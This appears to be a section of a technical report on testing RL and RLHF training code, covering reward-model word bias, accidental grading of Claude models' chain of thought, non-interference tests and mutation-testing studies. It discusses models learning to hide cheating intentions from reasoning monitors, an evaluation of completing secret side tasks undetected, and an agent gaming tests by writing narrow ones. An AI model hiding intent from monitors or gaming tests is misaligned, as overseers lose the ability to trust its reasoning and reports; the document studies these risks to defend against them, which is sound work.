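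The company compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality scored outputs with the words higher, where about half would be expected if the words made no difference. This comparison can't fully separate the effect of the words from that of the playful style around them, which the reward was meant to encourage. A test could separate them by changing only the creature word, for example from "a little goblin in your code" to "a little bug in your code". *EST-PRM* (2026) applies the same idea to models that score chains of reasoning. It edits a chain without changing whether it is correct, and calls any rise in the score "reward inflation".

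For every word in the vocabulary, a program can compare the rewards of responses to the same prompt that do and don't contain it. This would test "goblin" even though nobody would have thought to write that test beforehand. With 20,000 words and a 5% significance level, about 1,000 would look suspicious by chance, so the search needs a correction like the one in *Reward Auditor*. It would also return words that are rewarded for good reason, such as "because" in an explanation. Someone would still have to read the list, but they would easily notice "goblin" if it were near the top.

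Even then, testing a single pair might not have been conclusive. As OpenAI remarks, one "little goblin" in an answer could be charming, and a reader might sensibly prefer the version that has it. The problem was the repetition across millions of answers, which a reward model that scores one response at a time cannot detect. A separate check could compare how often the policy and the reference policy use each word, and flag any rare word that becomes several times more common.

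That check should also cover prompts where the reward does not apply. Training gave the Nerdy reward only on prompts with the Nerdy instructions, but creature words rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. The company thinks that reusing the model's outputs as training examples helped spread these words. GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause, and it had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress mentions of goblins.

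## Reasoning text that reached Anthropic's reward code

A grader can also fail because its input includes text that should have been excluded. Many language models write out private reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs that a model intends to cheat or deceive. If training penalises a model for revealing such intentions in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave them out but still cheat or deceive, so developers try to keep the reasoning out of the reward calculation.

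In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report that accompanies the model, to clarify that it still did not train on the model's reasoning (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, disclosed that, contrary to this practice, a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. (An episode is one attempt at a task.) In some cases preference models, another name for reward models, also received the reasoning. The error was confined to environments for operating a computer through its graphical interface, for office work, and for a small set of science and mathematics tasks. An environment is a group of tasks together with the code that runs and grades them. The same error had affected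 Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic is uncertain how much the error changed the final model's reasoning. It considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing the reasoning down. One of its tests gives the model a secret side task and measures how often it finishes the task undetected. On transcripts with long reasoning, the rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.6 was trained with the same error, and Mythos Preview was far more capable, so the error may not have contributed to the rise.

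### A fault that came back

Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, criticised Anthropic's processes in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. An earlier, separate error had exposed reasoning to the graders in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning had also reached the graders, but Redwood blames that case on unclear priorities about whether to avoid this. No test of the code could have caught it, because nobody had settled what the code should do.

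The problem continued after April. A commenter on Redwood's post gives a figure of 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives roughly 0.1%. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic at first reported only "a small fraction of episodes". According to Webull, a trading platform that carries financial news, a later company report put the share at 2.7% or more for Mythos 5 and the related model Fable 5, and described new controls meant to bring it below 0.1%.

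The same commenter points out that the drop from 7.8% to 0.1% made no significant difference to how often the model finished secret side tasks undetected. This is only weak evidence that the exposure did little harm, because the two models differ in other ways. Later models also learn partly from the transcripts of earlier ones, so an effect of the exposure could persist after the exposure itself had fallen.

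Before training, Anthropic checked its environments for tasks that a model could cheat on and for prompts that did not match their rewards. It fixed many problems but has not measured how many the checks miss. An environment with a sensible task and accurate scores could pass both checks even if its reward code also received the model's reasoning. Redwood guesses that many groups were building environments in parallel, that any of them could make this mistake, and that nobody was responsible for preventing it across all of them.

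### Replacing the reasoning and keeping the rest

The property that the code lacked is non-interference, a term from computer security. It means that changing one input has no effect on a given output. Let x be the prompt, c the reasoning, and y everything else in the record of an episode, including the model's actions and its final answer. The reward R must then satisfy

R(x, c, y) = R(x, c′, y)

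for any replacement reasoning c′. This is a metamorphic relation.

Redwood proposes testing it directly. The tester takes random trajectories (records of whole episodes), changes the reasoning independently of everything else, and sees whether the reward function's output changes. For a grader that always gives the same input the same score, the test could look like this:

```
for each environment:
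    for several recorded trajectories t:
        expected = production_reward(copy of t)
        for c in replacement_texts:
            u = copy of t, with its reasoning replaced by c
            assert production_reward(u) == expected
```

`production_reward` has to include the code that assembles the grader's input, because that code can let the reasoning in. A test with hand-made inputs would skip it, as the attack tests for the Greek reward presumably did. In computer-use tasks, the grader may also inspect files or the screen. The test should grade fresh copies of a saved final state, since repeating the model's actions could leave the machine in a different state.

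After the test replaces the reasoning, the policy must not write a new answer, because a new answer might deserve a different score and correct code could then fail. Anthropic did let the model continue from altered reasoning in another experiment, which tested whether Mythos Preview was hiding information in its choice of words. Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning with a paraphrase and found that it solved mathematics problems just as well.

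Commenters on Redwood's post disagreed about whether the exposed reasoning could have affected training. One argued that it was irrelevant in these environments because the reward depends on whether the model completed the task, not on its reasoning. Another replied that a reward model would give a lower score to a stated intention to cheat, even if its instructions mentioned only task completion. They could both be right about different environments. A program that checks the cells of a finished spreadsheet will ignore any reasoning it receives, whereas a preference model processes all the text it is given. Anthropic could run the replacement test on the affected environments to find out which rewards depended on the reasoning.

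### Graders that vary from run to run

A language model acting as a grader may give the same trajectory a 6 on one run and a 7 on the next, so the assertion above would fail even if the grader's input contained no reasoning. Redwood expects that a test could still automatically detect differences larger than this variation. One way is to grade the original and altered trajectories many times, equally often, and compare their average scores.

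Suppose scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, and the test raises an alarm when the two versions' average scores differ by more than three standard errors. Catching a one-point shift 95% of the time then takes about 44 gradings of each version, while catching a shift of a tenth of a point as reliably takes about 4,300.

The test should also compare each kind of replacement text with the original separately. If a grader adds marks for confident reasoning and deducts marks for hesitant reasoning, the two effects may cancel out in an average over both kinds.

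Effects too small for such a test could still influence a long training run. OpenAI found in 2026 that graders had read the reasoning of some of its recent models during training, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The company built a system to detect such exposure automatically and ran it on past training runs. Comparisons of graders with and without access to the reasoning showed no clear difference, but Redwood notes that two graders without access might disagree 3% of the time because their prompts differ slightly, which would hide a 1% effect. It also estimates that if the reasoning's effect on the reward is one ten-thousandth of the reward's overall variation, training on N trajectories changes the reasoning about as much as training on N/10,000 trajectories graded on reasoning alone. Redwood knows of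 no strong evidence against this simple scaling, but says the leading laboratories probably know much more about it.

An engineer can avoid the noise by checking what the grader receives instead of what it returns. The test puts a random string, such as "qx7-plover-3391", into the reasoning, records every input to the reward code and its graders, and searches those inputs for the string. A single match proves that reasoning reached the reward code or a grader, however noisy the scores are. The test also finds leaked reasoning that the current grader ignores but a future one might use. It can miss reasoning that another program has summarised or translated, because the string may not survive. It therefore doesn't replace the first test. Types can prevent some of these leaks earlier by hiding the reasoning from the reward function.

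### Auditing 100 random episodes

Redwood also suggests manually reading the exact input to the reward function for 100 random episodes. It thinks this would probably have caught the 8% fault if the reader knew that the input should not contain reasoning. If a fault affects a share p of episodes, the chance that none of the 100 contains it is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The table applies this formula to the reported shares, assuming that the reader recognises the fault on sight.

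| Share of episodes | Reported for | Chance that 100 episodes miss it | Episodes needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview | 0.02% | 36 |
| 2.7% | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (lower bound) | 6.5% | 110 |
| 0.1% | Opus 4.8 | 90% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | Opus 4.6, earlier error (upper bound) | 99% | about 30,000 |

An afternoon of reading would almost certainly have exposed the largest fault but missed the smallest. Small faults may still do harm. Redwood thinks the earlier Opus 4.6 error could plausibly have affected the model's behaviour because it came near the end of training, and suggests concentrating some auditing on such influential stages.

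Random sampling is inefficient here because the fault is in the environment's code. If that code passes the reasoning to the grader, it probably does so in every episode, so one trajectory can be enough to reveal the fault. Suppose a company has 2,000 environments, and the only faulty one supplies 0.01% of the episodes. A random audit would need about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of including one from the faulty environment. Testing one trajectory from each environment takes 2,000 and is certain to include the faulty one.

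The test should therefore run once for every environment, before the environment enters training. This also avoids a difficulty that Redwood raises about its own audit, which relies on a representative sample of episodes that may not be available before the first production run.

Testing a single trajectory is not enough if the environment's code has several branches. For example, an environment might send the grader only the final answer when the model finishes normally, but the whole transcript when the model runs out of time, so the recorded trajectories should include both cases. Engineers also need to repeat the test whenever someone changes the environment, the grader or the code that connects them, and to run it with the settings of each training stage.

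Redwood estimates that noticing the fault in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that building a process to catch faulty environments somewhat reliably before training should have taken a couple of person-weeks. It introduces these figures with "wildly speculate" because its staff had not seen Anthropic's systems. The loop itself is only a few lines long. Most of the work would probably be making hundreds of separately written environments save and regrade their trajectories the same way, and an outsider can't easily judge how long that takes. One commenter called this kind of error a solved problem in software development, where teams routinely run such integration tests before a release.

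### Choosing the replacement text

A test that replaces the reasoning text and checks whether the reward changes can miss a grader that reacts only to rare content, because that content may appear in neither the original reasoning nor the replacement. In its review of OpenAI's case, Redwood imagines a policy that mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and a grader that lowers the reward only for those mentions. Over time, the policy could learn not to mention the wish. A replacement test on 100 recorded trajectories would have only about a 10% chance of including one such mention. If it included none and swapped in ordinary reasoning from other episodes, every reward would stay the same.

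The tester can improve the odds by planting text that a grader is likely to react to. Take an attempt at a mathematics problem that ends in a wrong answer, where the reasoning contains neither the right answer nor anything suspicious. Three faulty graders would respond to the tests as follows:

| What the grader does with the reasoning | Ordinary reasoning from another episode | Planted admission of cheating | Planted correct answer | Search for a random string |
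|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the right answer anywhere in the transcript | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| Lowers the reward for admitting to cheating | missed | caught | missed | caught |
| Receives it and ignores it | missed | missed | missed | caught |

Useful plants include a plan to deceive the user, a remark about being tested, and a confident statement that the work is correct. The confident statement is worth trying because Anthropic's tests of its training monitors included a case in which a grader accepted a wrong answer that the model had stated confidently enough. No list of plants will cover everything a language-model grader might react to. Searching the grader's inputs for a random string doesn't require guessing what the grader reacts to, so it is the better first test wherever the engineer can record those inputs.

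### Influence through the answer

Reasoning is supposed to affect the reward indirectly, through the answer. Better reasoning leads to better answers, which get higher rewards, and the optimiser then makes both the answer and the reasoning before it more likely. The test holds the answer fixed, so this indirect effect does not make it fail.

Some rewards are meant to depend on the reasoning. The Greek training run rewarded the model for reasoning in Greek, so non-interference would be the wrong requirement for it. A penalty on long responses may also count the reasoning toward the length. If it does, the replacement reasoning should have the same number of tokens as the original, so that the test checks that only the length of the reasoning affects the reward.

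Training can also put pressure on reasoning without passing it to any reward code. Anthropic says it fine-tuned models on transcripts from earlier models, some of which it selected using filters with access to the reasoning. A transcript that a filter rejects never becomes a training example, and a test of rewards would not cover this filtering. Some of the fine-tuning transcripts also trace back, through several generations of models, to models that had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

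Rewarding only the answers can also change the reasoning. Redwood calls this spillover and thinks it may well have affected OpenAI's models more than the small amount of accidental grading did. In Redwood's criticism of Anthropic, one of Redwood's researchers makes a similar guess about Claude. He thinks Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, mainly because they don't distinguish strongly between the reasoning and the answer and sometimes do their thinking in the answer. A grader that is supposed to read the answer may penalise the thinking it finds there, and the effect may carry over to the model's private reasoning. Code that trains a model this way still satisfies non-interference exactly.

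## How many planted bugs do tests of reinforcement learning programs find?

Mutation testing evaluates a test by planting bugs in the code and counting how many the test detects. Since 2023 several groups have applied it to reinforcement learning, mostly on small control problems such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Detection rates range from about a third to about nine tenths, and much of the difference comes from what the tests check. Tests that check single updates do well, whereas tests that check only the agent's behaviour miss many bugs or raise false alarms.

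### Comparing each update with its formula

*Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning* (Varshosaz, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2023) tested programs that use temporal-difference learning, an older family of algorithms. These programs keep an estimate of how much reward will follow each action in each situation. After every step, the program moves one estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus a discounted estimate of the reward still to come.

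The algorithms differ in how they get that second estimate. Suppose the current estimate is 3, the reward is 1, the discount is 0.9, and the program moves halfway to the target. The next situation offers two actions with estimates of 2 and 4. The agent chooses between them at random and picks the first.

| Algorithm | Estimate it uses | Target | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the highest, 4 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
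| SARSA | the chosen action's, 2 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Expected SARSA | the average, 3 | 3.7 | 3.35 |

Textbooks draw these rules as diagrams. The researchers defined a small formal language for the diagrams and wrote an interpreter that computes the update each one describes. Their QuickCheck-style tests check the real implementation's updates against the interpreter's. In this example, a Q-learning program that used SARSA's rule by mistake would return 2.9 instead of 3.8. If both next actions had an estimate of 4, all three rules would give 3.8 and the test would pass, so the test generator has to produce unequal estimates.

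A mutation tool called Stryker4s planted the bugs, according to the description of the code that the researchers published with ICFP (2023), a conference on functional programming. For three quarters of the programs, the tests detected 90% of the planted bugs. Generic tests, which apply to any problem written with the researchers' library and require no extra work from its users, caught almost half of all the planted bugs. Ghaffari (2025) points out in *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often have to write their own algorithms and tasks, but tend to blame the modelling when the results disappoint.

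The gradient test for KL penalties applies the same approach to RLHF, and neither test can detect a mistake in its own specification.

### Checking that behaviour follows the reward

Some tests need no specification of the algorithm. In *Fuzzy Logic Guided Reward Function Variation*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) treated the program as a black box. They gave it made-up rewards and checked whether the agent's behaviour changed to match.

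Their tool picks some situations at random and pairs each with an ideal action. It then replaces the task's usual reward with one that rises as the agent's behaviour gets closer to these pairs. The tool measures this closeness, called compliance, using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. If the agent's situation matches a chosen one to degree 0.8 and its action matches the ideal action to degree 0.5, the step's compliance is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

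If the program is correct, compliance should rise during training. The tool averages compliance over each training epoch, fits a straight line to the averages, and counts a downward slope as a failure. If compliance levels off, the tool also checks that it doesn't later stay well below that level for five epochs in a row. The tool repeats these checks for ten random sets of ideal actions, and the program passes if at least seven show the expected trend.

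The researchers planted bugs in Stable Baselines3, a widely used reinforcement learning library, and tested 56 faulty versions alongside five correct ones. Five people judged the same programs by watching animations of the agent before and after training and looking at its reward and loss curves.

| Judge | Frozen Lake (36 bugs) | Mountain Car (20 bugs) | False alarms (5 correct programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
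| Fuzzy-logic tool | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| People | 23 | 8 | 1 |

(The percentages in the paper's text imply that the tool found a tenth bug on Frozen Lake and raised one false alarm.) The researchers conclude that the tool does better than people in complex environments, but they base this on a difference of two bugs. With PPO, the algorithm closest to those used on language models, the tool found only 3 of 23 bugs, while people found 10.

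The rule may explain some of the missed bugs. A program that learns at half the proper speed still shows a rising trend and passes. A program that learns nothing can also pass, because if its compliance fluctuates at random, about half of the slopes will be positive, and the chance of getting at least seven positive slopes out of ten is 17%.

### An energy that should always fall

In 2025 the same team, Zhang, Song and colleagues, published *A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software*, which describes an oracle that requires more than an upward trend. It uses Lyapunov stability theory, a branch of control engineering. For certain systems, an engineer can define an "energy" that falls at every step under a good controller, much as a marble in a bowl loses energy until it rests at the bottom.

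A simple example is a system whose state is one number, X, which grows by 20% per step if left alone. A controller that subtracts 0.7X changes the state to 1.2X − 0.7X = 0.5X. A state of 2 then becomes 1, and the energy, defined as X², falls from 4 to 1. If an agent adds 0.1X instead, the state rises from 2 to 2.6 and the energy rises from 4 to 6.76.

The test has four steps:

1. Generate 20 random systems that a simple controller can stabilise, and compute an energy function for each.
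2. Train an agent on each system, with a reward that increases as the energy falls and the state approaches its resting point.
3. Place each agent in 800 random states, let it act once, and count how often the energy falls.
4. Accept an agent if the energy falls from enough of those states, and accept the program if enough of its 20 agents pass.

The researchers tried 15 combinations of the two thresholds on 56 buggy and 56 correct versions of three algorithms from Stable Baselines3. Most of the bugs were artificial, but three versions contained real bugs from the library's history. One of these versions recorded the wrong flag for whether an episode had ended. The table shows two of the settings and the results of three human judges. "100% / 75%" means the energy must fall from every state for at least 75% of the agents.

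| Judge | A2C (19 bugs) | PPO (22 bugs) | TD3 (15 bugs) | All 56 bugs | False alarms on 56 correct versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, 100% / 75% | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 15 |
| Oracle, 95% / 75% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 34 | 0 |
| People | 12 | 15 | 11 | 38 | 38 |

The strict setting caught the most bugs. All 15 of its false alarms were on TD3, where it rejected every version, both correct and buggy, so its 15 correct verdicts there don't show that it can tell the two apart. On the other two algorithms, it found 30 of 41 bugs with no false alarms, a good result for a test that doesn't use the code.

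The 56 correct versions provide limited evidence about false alarms, because they are three programs with harmless instructions added and so amount to little more than three independent cases. The researchers also compared thresholds on the same programs they report results for, and they say the best way to set the thresholds is still an open problem.

The people did no better than guessing, since they rejected 38 buggy versions and 38 correct ones. The procedure made this likely, because they judged six recordings of each program and rejected it if any one looked wrong. If the recordings were independent, a 17% chance of calling each recording of a correct program abnormal would lead to the program being rejected 68% of the time. They also spent only about half a minute on each recording, and they watched a car and a pendulum, while the oracle used its own linear systems. The comparison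 therefore doesn't show how much of the difference in results came from the judge and how much from the test task.

Both oracles can miss objective specification errors. They supply their own rewards, as probe environments do, so they never run the code that computes the real reward. They can also miss errors of scale, because multiplying the reward by ten does not change which controller is best.

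### Planted faults in rewards and losses

Two other tools plant faults that imitate mistakes developers have reported. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2023) introduces one of them, RLMutation, which plants 11 kinds of fault. Four concern only the reward or the loss: a wrong loss function, rewards processed in the wrong order, missing discounting, and noise added to the reward. Another three return a wrong reward together with a wrong observation. The rest include a missing end-of-episode state and the wrong optimiser.

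The researchers trained 20 agents with each fault and 20 without it, for three algorithms on two tasks, CartPole and LunarLander. They compared three ways of deciding whether a fault had been caught. The first pairs each faulty agent with a healthy one and counts the fault as caught if the faulty agent scores less than 90% of the healthy one's score in at least 80% of pairs. The second applies a statistical test to the two groups' scores. The third checks whether faulty agents differ from healthy ones more than healthy ones differ from each other. The table shows in how many combinations of task and algorithm each method detected the fault.

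| Planted fault | Paired scores | Statistical test | Difference from healthy spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong loss function | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Rewards in the wrong order | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| No discounting | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Noise added to the reward | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The wrong loss function was so easy to detect that the researchers suggest ignoring it in future studies. Other errors in a loss may be harder to find. The planted error ruined training, while the bugs in DeepSpeed and OpenRLHF together lowered a model's benchmark score by about a tenth.

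Whether a test on final scores would detect a loss of that size depends on how much healthy agents' scores vary. On LunarLander, healthy agents trained with A2C averaged 141 points with a standard deviation of 56. With 20 healthy and 20 faulty agents, a fault would have to lower the average score by roughly 50 points, about a third, for a standard test to detect it 80% of the time. Healthy PPO agents averaged 262 with a standard deviation of 16, so a drop of 14 points, or about 5%, would be enough.

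The missed reward noise is less worrying than it looks. If the noise averages zero, it doesn't change the best policy, and training can average it out. Egashira and colleagues similarly found that random verifier errors did much less harm than some systematic ones.

In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) based their faults on 2,787 posts and code changes by people using existing reinforcement learning libraries. They sorted these into 48 types of fault, derived 15 kinds of planted bug and implemented eight of them. Three of the 15 concern the reward function. The tool can change the discount factor, but it can't make the reward sparser or change its scale, because those two changes need separate code for every task. The study therefore did not measure the reward fault closest to this report's subject.

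The tool does change the entropy coefficient, which, like β in RLHF, sets the weight of one term in the objective. On CartPole with PPO, none of the changed values made a detectable difference. On LunarLander all of them did, but the detection rate depended on the tests. Each test is a starting position for the trained agent. With 50 easy positions, the researchers detected the change in 10% of the agents. With 100 positions chosen by a neural network that predicts failures, they detected it in 78%.

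As the CartPole result suggests, a test can't detect a wrong coefficient from the final score if a toy task is so easy that the agent masters it with almost any coefficient. A test can avoid this problem by using a task whose best policy depends on the coefficient, as the two-response training run does with β.

*μPRL* also shows how much a detection rate depends on the bugs. When the researchers tried their easy and difficult starting positions on RLMutation's bugs, the easy ones caught between 83% and 100%, and the difficult ones did no better. On *μPRL*'s own bugs for LunarLander with PPO, the easy positions caught 8% on average and the difficult ones 73%. So a test suite could catch over 80% of obvious bugs and still miss most subtle ones.

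### Rules learned from healthy runs

The tools described so far compare trained agents or check updates against a formula. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents TrainCheck, a tool developed at the University of Michigan that instead monitors a training run as it happens. TrainCheck automatically infers invariants, which are rules that should hold throughout training, and checks whether the run follows them.

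The researchers' main example comes from the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. The developers had split most layers across GPUs but kept full copies of some small ones on every GPU. A bug in DeepSpeed applied gradient clipping to those small layers on only the first GPU, so the copies drifted apart, violating the invariant that copies of the same weights must stay equal. The loss looked normal, and nobody noticed for ten days.

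TrainCheck finds such rules by recording function calls and state changes in programs that work well, such as official tutorials. It fills in general templates, such as "these two values are always equal" or "this call always comes before that one", and keeps the statements that hold in the recordings. It also infers when each rule applies. For example, the rule about equal weights holds only for layers that the developers have not split.

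Researchers reproduced 20 real silent errors from deep learning programs, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training iteration. Detectors that watch signals such as the loss found two, according to Michigan Engineering's *Improving AI models* (2025). TrainCheck's reports identified the exact cause in ten cases and came close to it in the other eight. The tool also found six previously unknown bugs in popular libraries, all of which the maintainers confirmed.

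TrainCheck's developers report a false-positive rate below 2% when it learns from five representative programs. If this is the share of rules that fail wrongly, a healthy run that checks 1,000 rules could raise nearly 20 false alarms. According to Michigan Engineering, the false alarms follow recognisable patterns that make them fairly easy to dismiss.

Learning rules from examples works only if the examples are correct. If TrainCheck learned from runs with the DeepSpeed bug that copied gradients to the CPU only after the first micro-batch, it might infer that a program should copy gradients once per batch. It would then pass every new run with the bug and flag runs of the repaired code. Learning from several programs helps if at least one is correct, because that program contradicts the false rule. It doesn't help if they all share the error, and several frameworks did share an error in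 loss averaging.

A flipped reward sign would probably escape detection even if all the examples were correct. The faulty program makes the same calls in the same order as a correct one, and its weights stay equal across GPUs. None of the templates described above tests whether a better response becomes more likely. Jiang and colleagues limit the tool to faults in the code and exclude poor choices of settings such as the learning rate, so a wrong β in a configuration file would probably be out of scope too.

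*TTrace* compares a distributed run with a trusted reference. It sets the tolerance for differences from a mathematical bound on rounding error, rather than learning it from past runs.

### What carries over to language models

The control-task studies needed many training runs. The Lyapunov oracle requires training 20 agents for each verdict, and the whole experiment took 2,240 runs at about three and a half minutes each on a laptop. The Greek reasoning model mentioned earlier took about 39 hours to train, so training it 20 times on the same hardware would take more than a month.

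In *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) kept their training runs short so that they could do many of them. They trained a language model on an arithmetic-style task in OpenRLHF, mostly for a few dozen steps or fewer. They planted 16 types of fault in 768 runs and none in another 11. They then built a monitor that tracks quantities such as reward, KL divergence, entropy and response length.

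The monitor's F1 score for detecting faults, which combines the share of faults found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 88% on obvious faults and 74% on subtle ones. Its score for naming the fault was 86% on obvious faults but only 42% on subtle ones. These results give little information about false alarms because so few runs were healthy. A monitor that always raised an alarm would have an F1 of about 99% on the full set if scored run by run.

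The selection of runs is a bigger problem for judging objective specification errors. The researchers discarded any run in which the planted fault did not produce the symptoms they expected. Most of their fault types are named after a symptom, for example "KL explosion" or "empty response". A bug like the one in TRL's KL correction, which reportedly left the loss and reward curves looking normal, would not have entered the benchmark.

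Repetition is cheap again if the test shrinks the policy instead of the run. The idea of varying the reward carries over well to a toy policy with eight possible responses:

```
for 20 random tables of unequal rewards for the 8 responses:
    policy = copy(reference)
    start  = average_reward(policy)     # exact, over all 8
    train(policy, rewards = table)
    assert average_reward(policy) > start
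```

This test uses the exact average over all eight responses, so judging the result doesn't require a sample of finished agents. It would catch a flipped sign and would usually catch code that pairs rewards with the wrong responses. It would miss a halved β because the average reward would still rise. To catch that error, the test has to compare the final probabilities with the formula for the best policy.

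Metamorphic tests can also find bugs in the software that training code runs on, without training a model to completion. *Improving Deep Learning Framework Testing with Model-Level Metamorphic Testing* (Mu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) inserts extra layers into a neural network and multiplies their output by zero, so the network's result should stay the same. It computes the zero indirectly to exercise more of the software. −(a + b)² is never positive, so a function that replaces negative numbers with zero always returns zero when applied to it. The method found 31 new bugs in PyTorch, MindSpore and ONNX, and developers confirmed 27 of them. It could not detect a flipped sign in the RLHF loss, because the original and altered networks would both compute the same wrong loss.

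Maintainers of language model frameworks already use some relations of this kind, though they rarely call them metamorphic. A DeepSpeed test checks that training with offloading matches training without it, verl's determinism tests run training twice and compare the reward curves, and NVIDIA's example for NeMo RL splits random losses into unequal micro-batches. But people used other methods to find the objective faults described in earlier sections. A contributor found the TRL bug by reading the code against DeepSeek's formula, Limozin and colleagues compared OpenRLHF with other frameworks, and Pan read scripts and logs line by line.

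None of the mutation studies ran the test suites of TRL, verl or OpenRLHF against planted bugs. The 90% detection rate for temporal-difference programs therefore shows what property-based tests can achieve with a written specification, but not how well these frameworks are tested now.

### Tests that AI agents write and run

Writing properties takes time, and AI agents could do much of the work. Maaz and colleagues tried an agent on general Python packages, and it based its properties on the code and documentation.

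Deriving a training objective's properties from its code carries the same risk as learning them from a faulty run. An agent that reads a loss function with a missing minus sign may conclude that the loss should rise with the advantage, and write a test that passes only if the error is present. People can make the same mistake. One developer took Liger's expected test values from TRL's faulty code.

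Amazon's Plumbline, which compares a framework's gradients with a separate reference, reduces this risk by limiting what its agent may decide. According to Wen and colleagues, a coding agent picks the settings to test, runs the checks and proposes causes for failures. The agent cannot change the rules for passing within a given version of the system, and no reference value comes from the code under test. A second agent reconstructs each finding from the raw records, and a person confirms it. If the system can't complete a comparison, it reports the result as inconclusive, not as a pass.

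Plumbline also tests some of its own checks. If a check's tolerance might be wide enough to hide a fault, the system plants that fault in a copy of the check's input, and the check passes only if it detects the fault. Other checks make omissions visible. For example, the system fills every weight with NaN before loading a model, so any weight the loader skips stays NaN.

Plumbline found 61 problems, eight of which Wen and colleagues were the first to report to the frameworks' developers. But Plumbline's loss check is designed for the average prediction error used in supervised training, so these results don't show how well an agent would test a reinforcement learning objective.

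A team could use mutation testing to measure how many planted bugs the tests find. It would give the agent the written formula and the functions' inputs and outputs, but not their code, and ask for property-based tests. It would then run those tests on the correct code and on copies with known faults, such as a flipped reward sign, a halved β, K3 in the reward, a recomputed denominator or a dropped micro-batch. Each fault changes only a few lines. The agent should not see the list of faults before writing the tests, because it could write one narrow test for each and score 100% without being any better at finding other faults.

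## Types that check sign, scale and data access

A test runs code on chosen inputs and settings, so it can miss a fault that only other inputs trigger. A type checker analyzes the code without running it. It gives every value a label, called a type, and rejects any operation whose inputs have incompatible types, such as dividing a number by text. That error cannot occur in code that passes, whatever the input, even in a branch that rarely runs.

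Ordinary types would not have caught the flipped sign in OpenAI's GPT-2 run, because rewards, penalties and losses are all floating-point numbers. But a type can also record an expression's curvature or unit, an array's shape, or a mathematical theorem.

### Curvature and sign in convex programming

Grant, Boyd and Ye introduced disciplined convex programming in 2006. The method accepts a problem only if it can verify that the problem minimises a convex function or maximises a concave one. Such problems are relatively easy to solve because any local optimum is also the best overall. A function is convex if it curves upwards like a bowl, concave if it curves downwards, and affine if its graph is straight.

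The Python library CVXPY applies the method by labelling every part of a formula with a sign and a curvature. Take this problem:

minimise (x − 3)² + 2|x|

Here x − 3 is affine, so its square is convex. The term 2|x| is also convex, because |x| is convex and multiplying it by a positive number keeps it convex. The sum of two convex functions is convex, so CVXPY accepts the problem, and the solution is x = 2. If someone writes "maximise" by mistake, CVXPY raises an error before the solver starts. *Disciplined Convex Programming*, in the manual for the R version, CVXR, explains a similar refusal by noting that a bowl generally has no finite maximum. CVXPY also rejects the problem if someone flips the sign of 2|x|, because its rules assign no curvature to the sum of a convex and a concave function.

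Checking whether nested functions are convex also requires checking monotonicity. A convex function of a convex function is convex if the outer function never decreases as its input increases. Squaring decreases over negative inputs, so this rule alone would reject (x²)², even though x² is never negative. *CVXPY* (2016) explains that the library tracks signs to accept such cases.

The rules sometimes reject a valid formula. For example, they reject √(x²) but accept |x|, which is equal to it (Zhang, Nobel and colleagues, *CVXPY 1.9*, 2026). The rules also ignore size. They use the sign, monotonicity and curvature of each function but not its values (*Polyak Minorant Method for Convex Optimization*, 2023). If the 2 in the example were 20, CVXPY would accept the problem and return x = 0.

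The RLHF objective fits these rules if the policy is small enough to list its probabilities. For a toy policy with eight possible responses, it looks like this:

```
p    = cp.Variable(8)                   # the policy's probabilities
beta = cp.Parameter(nonneg=True)
kl   = cp.sum(cp.rel_entr(p, ref))      # convex in p
goal = cp.Maximize(scores @ p - beta * kl)
```

The average score is affine in the probabilities and the KL divergence is convex, so the objective is concave and CVXPY accepts it. Without `nonneg=True`, CVXPY could not determine the sign of the penalty and would reject the objective. The table compares this curvature rule with the relative check from the section on flipped signs, which requires the score and the penalty to have opposite effects.

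| Objective to maximise | Curvature | CVXPY | Relative check |
|---|---|---|---|
| r − β KL (intended) | concave | accepts | pass |
| −r − β KL | concave | accepts | fail |
| r + β KL | convex | rejects | fail |
| −r + β KL | convex | rejects | pass |

CVXPY misses a flipped sign on the reward because an affine expression can be either minimised or maximised, as *Disciplined Convex-Concave Programming* (2016) notes. It does catch a flipped sign on the penalty, and the two checks together reject all three wrong objectives.

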